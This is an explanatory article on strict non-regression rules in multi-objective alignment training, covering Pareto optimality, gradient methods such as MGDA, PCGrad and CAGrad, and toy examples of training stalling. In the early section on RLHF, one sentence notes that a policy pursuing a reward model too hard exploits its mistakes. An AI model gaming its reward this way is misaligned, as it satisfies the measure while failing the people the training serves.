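# Strict Non-Regression Constraints and Stalled Progress in Multi-Objective Alignment

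## What does it mean to require that no objective ever gets worse?

Multi-objective alignment means training one AI model towards several goals at once. For a chatbot, these usually include helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and often good performance in each language or for each group of users. An *objective* is one of these goals together with the number that measures it. Developers can train the model under a *strict non-regression rule*, which means that no objective may get worse by any amount from one evaluation to the next.

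Requiring that no objective ever gets worse seems prudent, but critics argue that it halts training at models that are worse than they need to be. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which version of the rule they mean and what kind of halt they have in mind.

### How developers tune a model on several objectives

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. It can then continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question or refuse a dangerous request, so developers train it further on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to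 train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to score higher.

In that last stage the language model goes by the name of *policy*, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training follows the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the model's internal numbers raises the expected score fastest. Take a small step, write new answers, compute a new gradient, repeat. Reward models make mistakes, though, and a policy that pursues one too hard ends up exploiting them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. With one reward model per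 objective, objective number $k$ looks in essence like this, as Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, set it up:

$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_k(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_k(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$'s answer probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

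The KL penalty keeps the new model *near* the old one but does not guarantee that it stays as good. InstructGPT is the standard example. Training on human preferences lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Raising $\beta$ reduced reward a lot and never fully restored scores on the two reading tests where they tried it. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in worked much better, although the final model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

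*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pattern common among 2026 models, in which a laboratory trains separate specialist models and then trains one student model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Because the student is still a single model, trade-offs between the specialists' skills can return during merging.

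### Comparing models that have several scores

Take four imaginary models, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| C | 85 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 68 | 90 | 80 |

Moving from A to B raises two scores and leaves honesty unchanged. This is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning at least one objective gets better and none gets worse. A model is *dominated* if another available model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B and D both dominate A, but no model in the table dominates B, C or D. These three are *Pareto optimal*, and their scores make up the *Pareto front*.

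Pareto optimality is a weaker standard than it sounds. D fails to dominate B only because B scores two points higher on helpfulness, even though D scores fifteen points higher on each of the other two objectives.

The usual way to choose between such models, or to train towards one of them, is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With equal weights, D wins with 79.3. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on each of the others, C wins. No choice of weights selects B, because B beats D only when helpfulness gets more than 88 percent of the weight, and at that point C beats B. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front in this way, and that nobody can say in practice what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies. They propose maximising one primary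 objective and setting a minimum for each of the others.

A weighted sum also permits losses. If the total goes up, the update counts as progress even when one of the objectives gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, measured how often this happens when small language models train on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity together. In 19 of 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of those 19 runs involved two Qwen2.5 models, while a Qwen3 model trained with the same procedure mostly improved on all three objectives. In a summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, which leaves little room for errors or content. Faithfulness to the source text rose, but coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

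They also derive when a single small update hurts an objective. To first order, an update with step size $\eta$ changes the expected reward $r_m$ on objective $m$ by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$, averaged over prompts, where $s$ is the weighted score. The expected reward on $m$ therefore rises if answers with high weighted scores also tend to do well on $m$, and falls if they tend to do badly on it, even as the overall weighted score rises.

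### What the rule protects

People mostly want a non-regression rule to protect what a total score would sacrifice, which tends to be safety properties and small groups of users. If a group writes two percent of the prompts, a slight gain for everyone else can outweigh a serious loss for that group in the average. Safety training can itself cause such losses. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efforts to make a model less toxic made it worse at handling text from under-represented groups. They add that an alignment tax, where aligned models are less capable at some tasks, gives people an incentive to use unaligned ones.

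One partial remedy is Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm under a limit. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average, a problem they call "safety compensation". For example, if a cost above zero means a harmful answer, a model whose two answers have costs of −10 and 5 averages −2.5 and meets a limit of zero, even though one answer is harmful. In one of their experiments, the starting model already met the average limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

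A model that starts well inside a limit of this kind can become more harmful and still comply, so the limit is not a non-regression rule. Safe RLHF also does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to provide such a guarantee for high-stakes uses.

### One name, several rules

The requirement that no objective gets worse doesn't specify when to check, which baseline the new model must match, how finely to break down the scores, or how large a drop counts as worse.

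Suppose half the users of a chatbot write in English and half in Swahili. The last released version scored 70 for helpfulness in English and 60 in Swahili. After more training, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) scored 76 in English and 66 in Swahili. The team then trained the model further, and the newest checkpoint scores 81 and 63. During this latest stretch of training, the average of the two scores dipped to 69 before recovering. On 40 of the Swahili test prompts, the newest checkpoint gives worse answers than the released version. Its harmlessness and honesty scores have not changed.

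| Rule | Relevant scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average, against the previous checkpoint, zero tolerance | 71 to 72 | passes |
| Average, checked at every update, zero tolerance | 71 to 69 on the way | fails |
| Each group, against the previous checkpoint, zero tolerance | Swahili 66 to 63 | fails |
| Each group, against the previous checkpoint, tolerance of 5 | Swahili down 3 | passes |
| Each group, against the last release, zero tolerance | Swahili 60 to 63 | passes |
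| Each prompt, against the last release, zero tolerance | 40 prompts worse | fails |

Developers can check for regressions at every training update or at release. Training involves thousands of updates, so in practice a check at each one can't be a full round of testing. It instead uses the gradients to predict how a small step will affect each objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents a method that corrects the step whenever the objectives' gradients conflict. A check at release can use real tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of high-value cases whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change substantially, to look for new factual errors, weakened refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse bias scores.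 A release check doesn't detect objectives that got worse during training and then recovered.

A non-regression rule may require the new model to match its immediate predecessor or a *baseline*, meaning a fixed earlier model. In one of Lu and Jiang's runs, accuracy climbed to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, which was still 0.34 above where it had started. That fall would violate a rule that compares each checkpoint with the previous one, but the model would still easily satisfy a rule that uses the untrained model as its baseline.

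The **tolerance** is the largest fall that a rule accepts. At zero tolerance, no model can fall below its predecessor, so none can fall below any earlier model. If each of $n$ checks instead accepts a fall of $\varepsilon$, the total fall can reach $n\varepsilon$. Regulators of medical software call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated it with proposed versions that were each worse by $\varepsilon/2$ on one measure of diagnostic accuracy and better by $\varepsilon/4$ on the other. If the measure that gets worse alternates, both are down by $\varepsilon/4$ after every two approvals. A policy that compared each version only with the latest approved one consistently allowed the decline, while policies that compared it with all earlier approved versions stopped it.

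The floors that Agnihotri and colleagues use in training are loose in the same way. Their algorithm periodically resets each floor to a fixed fraction of an earlier policy's score. With a fraction of 0.9, five resets could in the worst case lower a floor to 59 percent of its first value. The rule allows this decline, but their final model did well on all three of its objectives.

At zero tolerance, a rule against regression is strictest when it applies to every prompt. An update that makes no prompt worse makes no group worse, and one that makes no group worse cannot lower the average, as long as the mix of users stays the same. Real updates routinely fail the per-prompt rule. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts "negative flips", items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Across five updates of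 open-weight models, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems in a set of programming tasks, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those problems. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference training on three datasets. Its reward model scored the trained model lower on 20.5 to 55.9 percent of prompts, depending on the dataset and the training method.

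Even a clearly better model can do worse on some individual items. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judge whether a document answers a search query. With one of the prompts tested, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7 percent of the items that Llama 3 had judged correctly, while Llama 3 misjudged 21.8 percent of those that Llama 3.1 judged correctly. A zero-tolerance rule on single items would have blocked the upgrade. Per-prompt constraints therefore usually allow some slack. Zhu and colleagues, for example, apply their corrective penalty only where the trained model falls more than a small $\varepsilon$ below the model it started from.

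### Three complaints that share the word "stalling"

A stalled run shows up as flat score curves. Three different situations produce this pattern, and they call for different remedies.

Training may have stopped at a dominated model. If the only route training can find from A to D in the table of four models runs through C, harmlessness falls from 70 to 60 before rising to 90. This is a *temporary regression*, a drop during training that is recovered by the end. A strict rule blocks the move to C and leaves the team with A, although D is better on every objective. Tan and colleagues describe this as a "valley" between the current model and a better one, which training can cross only if some objective declines for a while. Methods that check every update stop at Pareto stationary points, where no small step improves every objective to first order, but such a point may still be dominated.

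Or training may have stopped at a Pareto-optimal model that nobody wanted. Suppose the run goes from A to B, which the rule allows. The rule then forbids moving from B to D, because helpfulness would drop from 70 to 68. It would have allowed a move straight from A to D, so the final model depends on the order in which training finds improvements. Allowing temporary losses would not help, because the two points of helpfulness never come back. To move to D, someone has to decide that gaining fifteen points each in harmlessness and honesty is worth that loss.

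Or training has not stopped, and is merely very slow. Conflicting objectives can leave only a short step that harms none of them. But runs without any non-regression rule crawl too. Lu and Jiang analyse weighted-sum training with an inequality in which $V$ is the current expected weighted score and $V^*$ the best attainable one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

When $\mu$ is small, the gradient can be nearly zero while the model is still far from the best score, and training can stay for a long time near solutions that favour the easy objectives. $\mu$ can be small because the policy initially gives the best answer very little probability. Slow training under a strict rule is therefore weak evidence against the rule until the same model has been trained without it.

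## How does training find a step that harms no objective?

A strict rule that applies at every update is usable only if training can find updates that satisfy it. For very small steps, a known procedure either finds a step that improves every objective or shows that none exists. Fliege and Svaiter (2000) described a version that needs no weights or ranking of the objectives in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*. Désidéri (2012) derived the procedure from the geometry of gradients in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, and machine-learning researchers call it MGDA.

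Désidéri intended the method as one part of the engineering design process. An earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* (2009), describes a cooperative phase in which all criteria improve. When they can no longer all improve together, the engineer either stops or moves to a competitive phase, in which some criteria improve at the expense of others. A strict non-regression rule allows only the cooperative phase.

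### The shortest mixture of gradients

Each objective has a loss that falls as its score improves. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the model's parameters by $-\eta v$, where $v$ is the chosen update vector and $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, loss $i$ then falls by $\eta\, g_i \cdot v$, so the dot product $g_i \cdot v$ is the rate at which objective $i$ improves, and a negative value means that it gets worse. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because using either one as $v$ raises the other objective's loss.

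Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought MGDA to deep neural networks. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each objective.
2. Consider every mixture $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ whose weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1.
3. Find the shortest mixture by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

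4. If its length is zero, stop, because the model is Pareto stationary. Otherwise use the mixture as $v$, update the model and start again.

The shortest mixture of the gradients, $v$, gives a step that harms no objective. For any gradient $g_i$, every point on the line segment from $v$ to $g_i$ is also a mixture, so none is shorter than $v$. This implies $g_i \cdot v \ge \|v\|^2$. Unless $v$ is zero, the right-hand side is positive, so a small step along $-v$ lowers every loss. Objectives with a positive weight all improve at exactly the rate $\|v\|^2$, and the rest improve at least that fast. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, prove the equality when every gradient has a positive weight.

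Fliege and Svaiter approached the problem from the other side. In the version that Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) analyse in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, with the sign of the step reversed to match the notation here, the update solves

$$\max_{v}\; \Big[\min_i\, g_i \cdot v \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2\Big]$$

This picks the update that maximizes the worst-case improvement minus a penalty on length, which keeps $v$ from growing without limit. It gives the same $v$ as MGDA. The smallest of the rates $g_i \cdot v$ is also the smallest value of $(\sum_i \alpha_i g_i)\cdot v$ over all mixtures, since an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. The structure of this problem lets us swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed mixture, the best $v$ is then the mixture itself, and the resulting value is half its squared length, so we need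 to find the mixture with the smallest squared length. The swap also makes the method practical, because we search over only one weight per objective instead of over the model's parameters, which can number in the billions.

With two objectives, the weight on $g_1$ has a closed form:

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

For more than two objectives, Sener and Koltun start with equal weights. They then repeatedly shift weight towards the objective that currently improves least, using the two-gradient formula to calculate how much to shift.

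### Conflict slows training long before it stops it

Suppose a toy model with two parameters has a helpfulness gradient of (2, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−2). The formula puts a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, which gives $v$ = (0.2, 0.6), and both losses fall at rate 0.4. The plain average of the gradients, (0.5, 0.5), lowers the helpfulness loss at rate 1 and the harmlessness loss at rate 0.

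Now change the harmlessness gradient to (−1, 0.1), which points almost directly against helpfulness. A step that improves both objectives still exists, but the common rate drops to about 0.0044, ninety times lower than before. For two conflicting gradients at an angle $\varphi$, the common rate is

$$\|v\|^2 = \frac{\|g_1\|^2\,\|g_2\|^2\,\sin^2\varphi}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

so it shrinks with the square of the sine as the angle approaches 180 degrees. Some of the slowdown comes from $v$ itself getting shorter, and a larger learning rate can make up for that. But even over the same distance travelled, the losses fall about nine times more slowly in the second case.

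In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) deliberately caused this slowdown. Ten clients trained a shared image classifier, each on its own data, while an attacker submitted a noisy copy of one client's gradient with the sign flipped. MGDA put a weight of nearly one half on each of the two opposed gradients. These largely cancelled, leaving updates too small to make much progress. Capping the weight on any one gradient led to larger updates and much higher accuracy for the clients, but the updates were no longer harmless to every objective. Without the attacker, MGDA performed about equally well with and without the cap. Under strict protection, then, one objective that is badly specified or has corrupted data can hold up all the others.

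### Two looser rules

Avoiding conflict can also speed training up. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, wanted to lower the total loss faster, and protecting individual objectives was a means to that end. They argue that conflict does most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the update, its own objective gains less than predicted, and the other objective loses more. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

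$$g_1 \;\leftarrow\; g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

and likewise for $g_2$, always using the original version of the other gradient. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. In the milder toy case, the helpfulness gradient becomes (1, 1) and the harmlessness gradient becomes (0, 1). Their average lowers the two losses at rates 1 and 0.5. Under strong enough conflict, unequal gradient sizes, high curvature and a large enough learning rate, Yu and colleagues prove that a PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary step does.

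With two objectives, PCGrad never raises either loss to first order. With three or more, it can, because removing one gradient's conflict with a second can bring back its conflict with a third. Suppose three gradients all conflict with each other and one is much longer than the rest. After PCGrad corrects the long gradient against each of the other two, it can still point against one of them strongly enough to raise that objective's loss.

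*CAGrad*, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, keeps the update close to the average gradient $g_0$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, define it as

$$\max_{v}\,\min_i\; g_i\cdot v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The setting $c$ controls how far the update may move away from the average gradient to help the objective that is doing worst. At $c = 0$ this is ordinary gradient descent, and for very large $c$ it approaches MGDA's direction. Liu and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point of the average loss when $c$ is below 1, whereas MGDA may stop at any Pareto stationary point. With $c$ that small, however, every permitted update may harm at least one objective.

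The table gives the rates at which the helpfulness and harmlessness losses fall in the toy model, in that order. A negative number means the loss rises.

| Update rule | Harmlessness gradient (−1, 1) | Harmlessness gradient (−1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 and 0 | 1 and −0.50 |
| MGDA | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.0044 and 0.0044 |
| PCGrad, averaged | 1 and 0.5 | 0.020 and 0.005 |
| CAGrad, $c$ = 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.24 |

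Under strong conflict, CAGrad halves the loss in harmlessness and keeps half the gain in helpfulness. A strict rule would reject that update because harmlessness still declines. CAGrad would find an update that passes in this case only if $c$ were at least 0.98.

### Why the guarantee weakens in a real training run

Everything so far concerns very small steps. Over a longer step, a loss can fall at first, as its gradient predicts, and then rise. Fliege and colleagues deal with this using a *line search*, which tries a full step and keeps halving it until every loss falls by at least a fixed fraction of what the gradients predict. They prove that the halving always ends and that the step size never drops below a fixed limit, which depends on how sharply the losses curve. With exact losses and gradients, no loss rises at any update, as a strict rule requires.

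They also show that the smallest update length in $k$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, the same worst-case rate as for gradient descent on a single loss. Hu and colleagues extend this rate to any mixture of the gradients that conflicts with none of them. Protecting every objective therefore doesn't worsen this worst-case rate. But the rate is for approaching Pareto stationarity, and closeness to Pareto stationarity is a weak indicator of how good the model is.

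Language-model training normally follows a preset learning-rate schedule, because a line search would mean recomputing every objective's loss several times per update. Without a line search, an MGDA update is certain to lower every loss only when the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast any of the gradients changes. Nobody knows $L$ for a large model.

Noise is a bigger problem, because training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. MGDA finds a step that is harmless for the batch but may not be harmless in general. Suppose the true harmlessness gradient is (−1, 0.1) but the batch gives (−1, −0.1). The shortest mixture becomes (0.002, −0.067), which raises the true harmlessness loss. An error that small hardly matters when gradients broadly agree, but it can reverse the outcome when they are nearly opposed. Mercier, Poirion and Désidéri (2018) prove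 in *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* that a version of MGDA for noisy gradients converges, but individual updates along the way can still do harm. Yu and colleagues point out that noise also has a benefit, because it makes exactly opposed gradients unlikely, so PCGrad rarely gets stuck at a point where they cancel.

Most developers pass the update vector to Adam or a similar optimiser, which changes its direction by adding momentum from earlier updates and rescaling each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On its first step, Adam keeps only the signs and moves every parameter by about the same amount, so it turns MGDA's (0.2, 0.6) into roughly (1, 1), and harmlessness stops improving. In the strong-conflict case, Adam also turns the update into (1, 1), and the harmlessness loss rises at rate 0.9, even though MGDA's step harmed no objective. A developer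 who wants the guarantee therefore has to check the update that the optimiser applies to the model.

### Fitting the idea to language models

MGDA needs a full gradient for every objective, which takes a lot of memory and computing time for a model with billions of parameters. It also favours small gradients. When one objective is nearly finished, its gradient is small and makes up most of the shortest mixture, so the objectives that still need work barely improve. The methods below change MGDA to address one or both problems, or to let users say which objectives matter more. Most give up part of MGDA's guarantee.

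*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the imbalance by dividing each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, usually 1 or 2, and then finding the shortest mixture of the rescaled gradients. Rescaling a gradient by a positive number doesn't change which updates help its objective, so the result still improves every objective to first order. The objectives no longer improve equally fast, because each one's rate is proportional to its gradient's length raised to the power $p$, as long as every gradient has positive weight in the mixture. To save memory, Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer in practice, so they can guarantee only that the update to that layer harms no objective. Changes to the layers below could still harm an objective more than the last layer's update helps it.

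P-GAPO lets users choose weights and adds up the normalised gradients in those proportions. This is another weighted sum, so it does not protect any objective from getting worse. In the milder toy case, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness is enough to make the harmlessness loss rise.

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) measure progress differently in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*. They use their method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They divide each gradient by its current loss, compute MGDA's weights from the results, and apply those weights to the original gradients. This gives more weight to objectives that seem far from finished. In their motivating example, where two losses have the same best point, plain MGDA stalled once one loss was nearly zero, because its tiny gradient received almost all the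 weight. MGDA-Decoupled got close to the best point in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for averaging the gradients equally.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the result as a shared descent direction, but the method does not guarantee one. With the milder toy gradients, a helpfulness loss of 1 and a harmlessness loss of 4 give weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, and the update is (−0.63, 0.88). Harmlessness improves quickly, while the helpfulness loss rises at a rate of about 1.3. The update would harm neither objective if the method applied the weights to the rescaled gradients that produced them. Instead, the method applies them to the original gradients, which removes that guarantee, and then passes the update through Adam.

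*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. It uses *advantages*, which measure how much better than expected a sampled piece of text scores on each reward. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and replaces the length of the gradient mixture with an upper bound that depends only on the advantages. The best mixture then uses only the smallest advantage. If a sample has advantages of 3 for humour and 0.5 for harmlessness, it contributes with strength 0.5. If its harmlessness advantage is −1, that advantage is set to zero and the sample contributes nothing. He and Maghsudi estimate that, with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, choosing the mixture takes about ten operations instead of a trillion.

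This method applies non-regression literally, since the model learns only from text with a positive advantage on every objective. If the advantages were exact, Lu and Jiang's covariance formula would imply that such learning harms no objective to first order, because the strength is positive only where every objective gains. He and Maghsudi prove convergence to a Pareto stationary point, assuming smooth losses, bounded rewards and a small enough learning rate, but their proof uses losses with negative advantages removed. An update of zero may only mean that no sampled text had a positive advantage on every objective, even though a better model exists nearby. The theorem also doesn't show that every objective's actual reward rises at each update.

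Conflict-averse descent can take user weights into account without simply minimising a weighted sum. RACO, a method by Chen and colleagues, replaces CAGrad's average gradient with the gradient of the user's weighted loss. It computes a correction in favour of the objective that is doing worst, and limits each objective's share of the correction to its user weight. Without this limit, the correction could push training towards an objective the user hardly cares about. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the limit can only improve the guaranteed progress on the weighted loss.

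RACO protects that weighted loss, but not the individual objectives. Any point that training settles towards is a stationary point of the weighted loss, and therefore Pareto stationary too. But in the strongly conflicting toy case, with equal weights and $c$ = 0.5, RACO takes the same step as CAGrad, and the harmlessness loss rises. RACO therefore does not enforce a strict non-regression rule, though it is a reasonable choice for someone who can state their weights and accept some objectives getting worse.

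*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains for one objective after another and tries to keep later training from interfering with earlier objectives. For example, it first trains for safety, then splits the resulting change in the model's weights into directions, ranked by how strongly they act. Training for helpfulness may use only the directions that matter little for safety, and the rest are protected. If the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions, the later update has no first-order effect on safety.

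That condition may well not hold, and the theorem about larger steps does not help. It assumes that the safety score curves upwards or not at all, and under that assumption it limits how much the score can *rise*. Preventing regression requires a limit on how much the score can fall. Downward curvature can make it fall, and one would expect such curvature when training has already brought the score near its maximum. In practice, Lin and colleagues use a test to choose how many directions to open up. They artificially strengthen the low-ranked directions and keep as many as they can while the safety reward stays within a tolerance. Because they run this test before helpfulness training, it shows that one simulated change was tolerable but cannot guarantee that the change made by training will be.

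## Where does such training stop, and is stopping there a failure?

MGDA stops when the model is *Pareto stationary*. With $f_i$ for the loss on objective $i$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, this means that some set of weights satisfies

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla f_i(\theta) = 0, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

No small step then lowers every loss to first order. A model can meet this condition too easily, because a single loss with a zero gradient can take all the weight, however much the others could still improve.

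Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary. If a point is not Pareto stationary, a small enough MGDA step lowers every loss, so the point is not Pareto optimal.

The converse holds when every loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. At a stationary point, the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i f_i$ has a zero gradient and is convex, so the point minimises it. No other model can be better on every objective, because it would lower that sum further. This makes the point *weakly Pareto optimal*, as Hu and colleagues state, and fully Pareto optimal if the losses are strictly convex. They also prove that, with convex losses, MGDA-like updates that never raise any loss approach the minimum of some weighted sum at a rate of $1/t$. A strict non-regression rule does no harm in the convex case, at least if any Pareto-optimal model is acceptable.

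Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so training can stop at a dominated model. *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning* (Ma, Du and Matusik, 2020) uses a further definition that helps distinguish these cases. A point is *locally Pareto optimal* if no point in some neighbourhood dominates it. If a stationary point is not locally Pareto optimal, there are models arbitrarily close by that dominate it, but the gradients at that point can't be used to find them.

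### A barrier

Take a model with a single parameter $x$ and the losses

$$f_1 = (3-x)^2, \qquad f_2 = x^2(x-3)^2$$

Training starts at $x = 0$.

| $x$ | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The model at $x = 3$ is far better on the first loss and equal on the second. But every continuous path from 0 to 3 passes through 1.5, where the second loss is about 5.06. A small step to the right raises the second loss, and a small step to the left raises both. A strict rule applied at every small update therefore keeps training at $x = 0$. Choosing directions more cleverly would not help, because $x = 0$ is locally Pareto optimal. It is also weakly Pareto optimal, since no model can get the second loss below zero, so weak optimality does not rule out a large improvement on one loss with no increase in the other.

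Dropping the rule doesn't guarantee an escape. Suppose training minimises a weighted sum with weight $w$ on the first loss. Differentiating shows that, for $x$ below 3, the sum keeps falling as $x$ grows only while

$$w + (1-w)(2x^2 - 3x) > 0$$

The lowest value of $2x^2 - 3x$ is −1.125, at $x = 0.75$, so training crosses the barrier only if $w$ is above $1.125/2.125$, or about 0.53. Above that weight, the second loss regresses temporarily, climbing to 5.06 before returning to zero. With equal weights, small gradient steps stop at $x = 0.5$, where the two gradients, −5 and 5, cancel. The model at $x = 3$ is better than this one on both losses. Stopping at $x = 0.5$ also leaves the second loss permanently worse than it was at the start. Some methods are designed to cross barriers, but a weighted sum does so only when the weights happen to be right.

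How often the developer checks for regressions matters as much as the rule itself. At $x = 0$ the first loss has gradient −6, so one ordinary gradient step on that loss with a learning rate of 0.5 lands exactly on $x = 3$. This step passes a check that compares only the two endpoints. The barrier blocks training only if someone evaluates the model partway across, or if the training method never moves the model from $x = 0$. MGDA never does, because its update vector there is zero, so the step is zero at any learning rate.

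Whether a tolerance helps depends on the baseline. If the second loss may rise at most 0.1 above its starting value, training stops at about $x = 0.11$. It would need a tolerance of 5.06 to get past the peak. If the second loss may instead rise by 0.1 from one update to the next, training with steps of length 0.01 reaches the end, because no step raises that loss by more than about 0.05. Tolerances measured against the latest version are risky because they allow this kind of gradual drift. Here the drift happens to end well, but a run that ended halfway would have passed every check and left the second loss at 5.06.

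### A curved valley

In the toy problem that Vári-Kakas and colleagues used to motivate their variant of MGDA, training also halts at a dominated point, but no barrier stands in the way. The model has two parameters, and the losses are

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\left[\exp\left((\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2\right) - 1\right]$$

The first loss is the squared distance to the point (0, 1). The second loss is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 and rises steeply on either side of it. Both losses are zero at (0, 1), since that point lies on the circle.

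Suppose training has reached (1, 0), where the first loss is 2 with gradient (2, −2) and the second loss is zero with gradient zero. MGDA puts all the weight on the second loss and halts. A step of 0.1 along the tangent, to (1, 0.1), would lower the first loss by 0.19 and raise the second by about 0.002. A zero-tolerance rule rejects this step, even though the tradeoff looks excellent.

The rule can be kept despite this rejection, because a slightly different step passes it. A step along a chord to a nearby point on the circle, at about (0.995, 0.0998), lowers the first loss by 0.20 and leaves the second at exactly zero. Sixteen steps of about this size reach (0, 1), and each passes the strict rule. If training followed the circle itself, it would pass even a check at every instant. The point (1, 0) is therefore not locally Pareto optimal. The first-order test wrongly implies that nothing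 can improve there because it relies on a gradient that is zero at that point.

Curvature reveals what the gradients miss. Ma and colleagues study how to move from one Pareto-optimal network to its neighbours, and for this they look for directions $v$ that satisfy

$$Hv = \sum_i \beta_i \nabla f_i$$

where $H$ is the weighted sum of the losses' second-derivative matrices, with the weights $\alpha_i$ from the stationarity condition, and the $\beta_i$ are any numbers. At (1, 0), $H$ has the entry 160 in the direction away from the circle's centre and zero along the tangent, so the only solutions point along the tangent. The gradient of the first loss then tells training which way round to go. A correction back onto the circle would still have to follow, to remove the 0.002. Ma and colleagues never build the full matrix, which would be hopeless for a large network. They use products of $H$ with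 a vector, whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, and about 50 iterations usually gave them good directions in networks with millions of parameters. That is still a good deal more work than an ordinary update.

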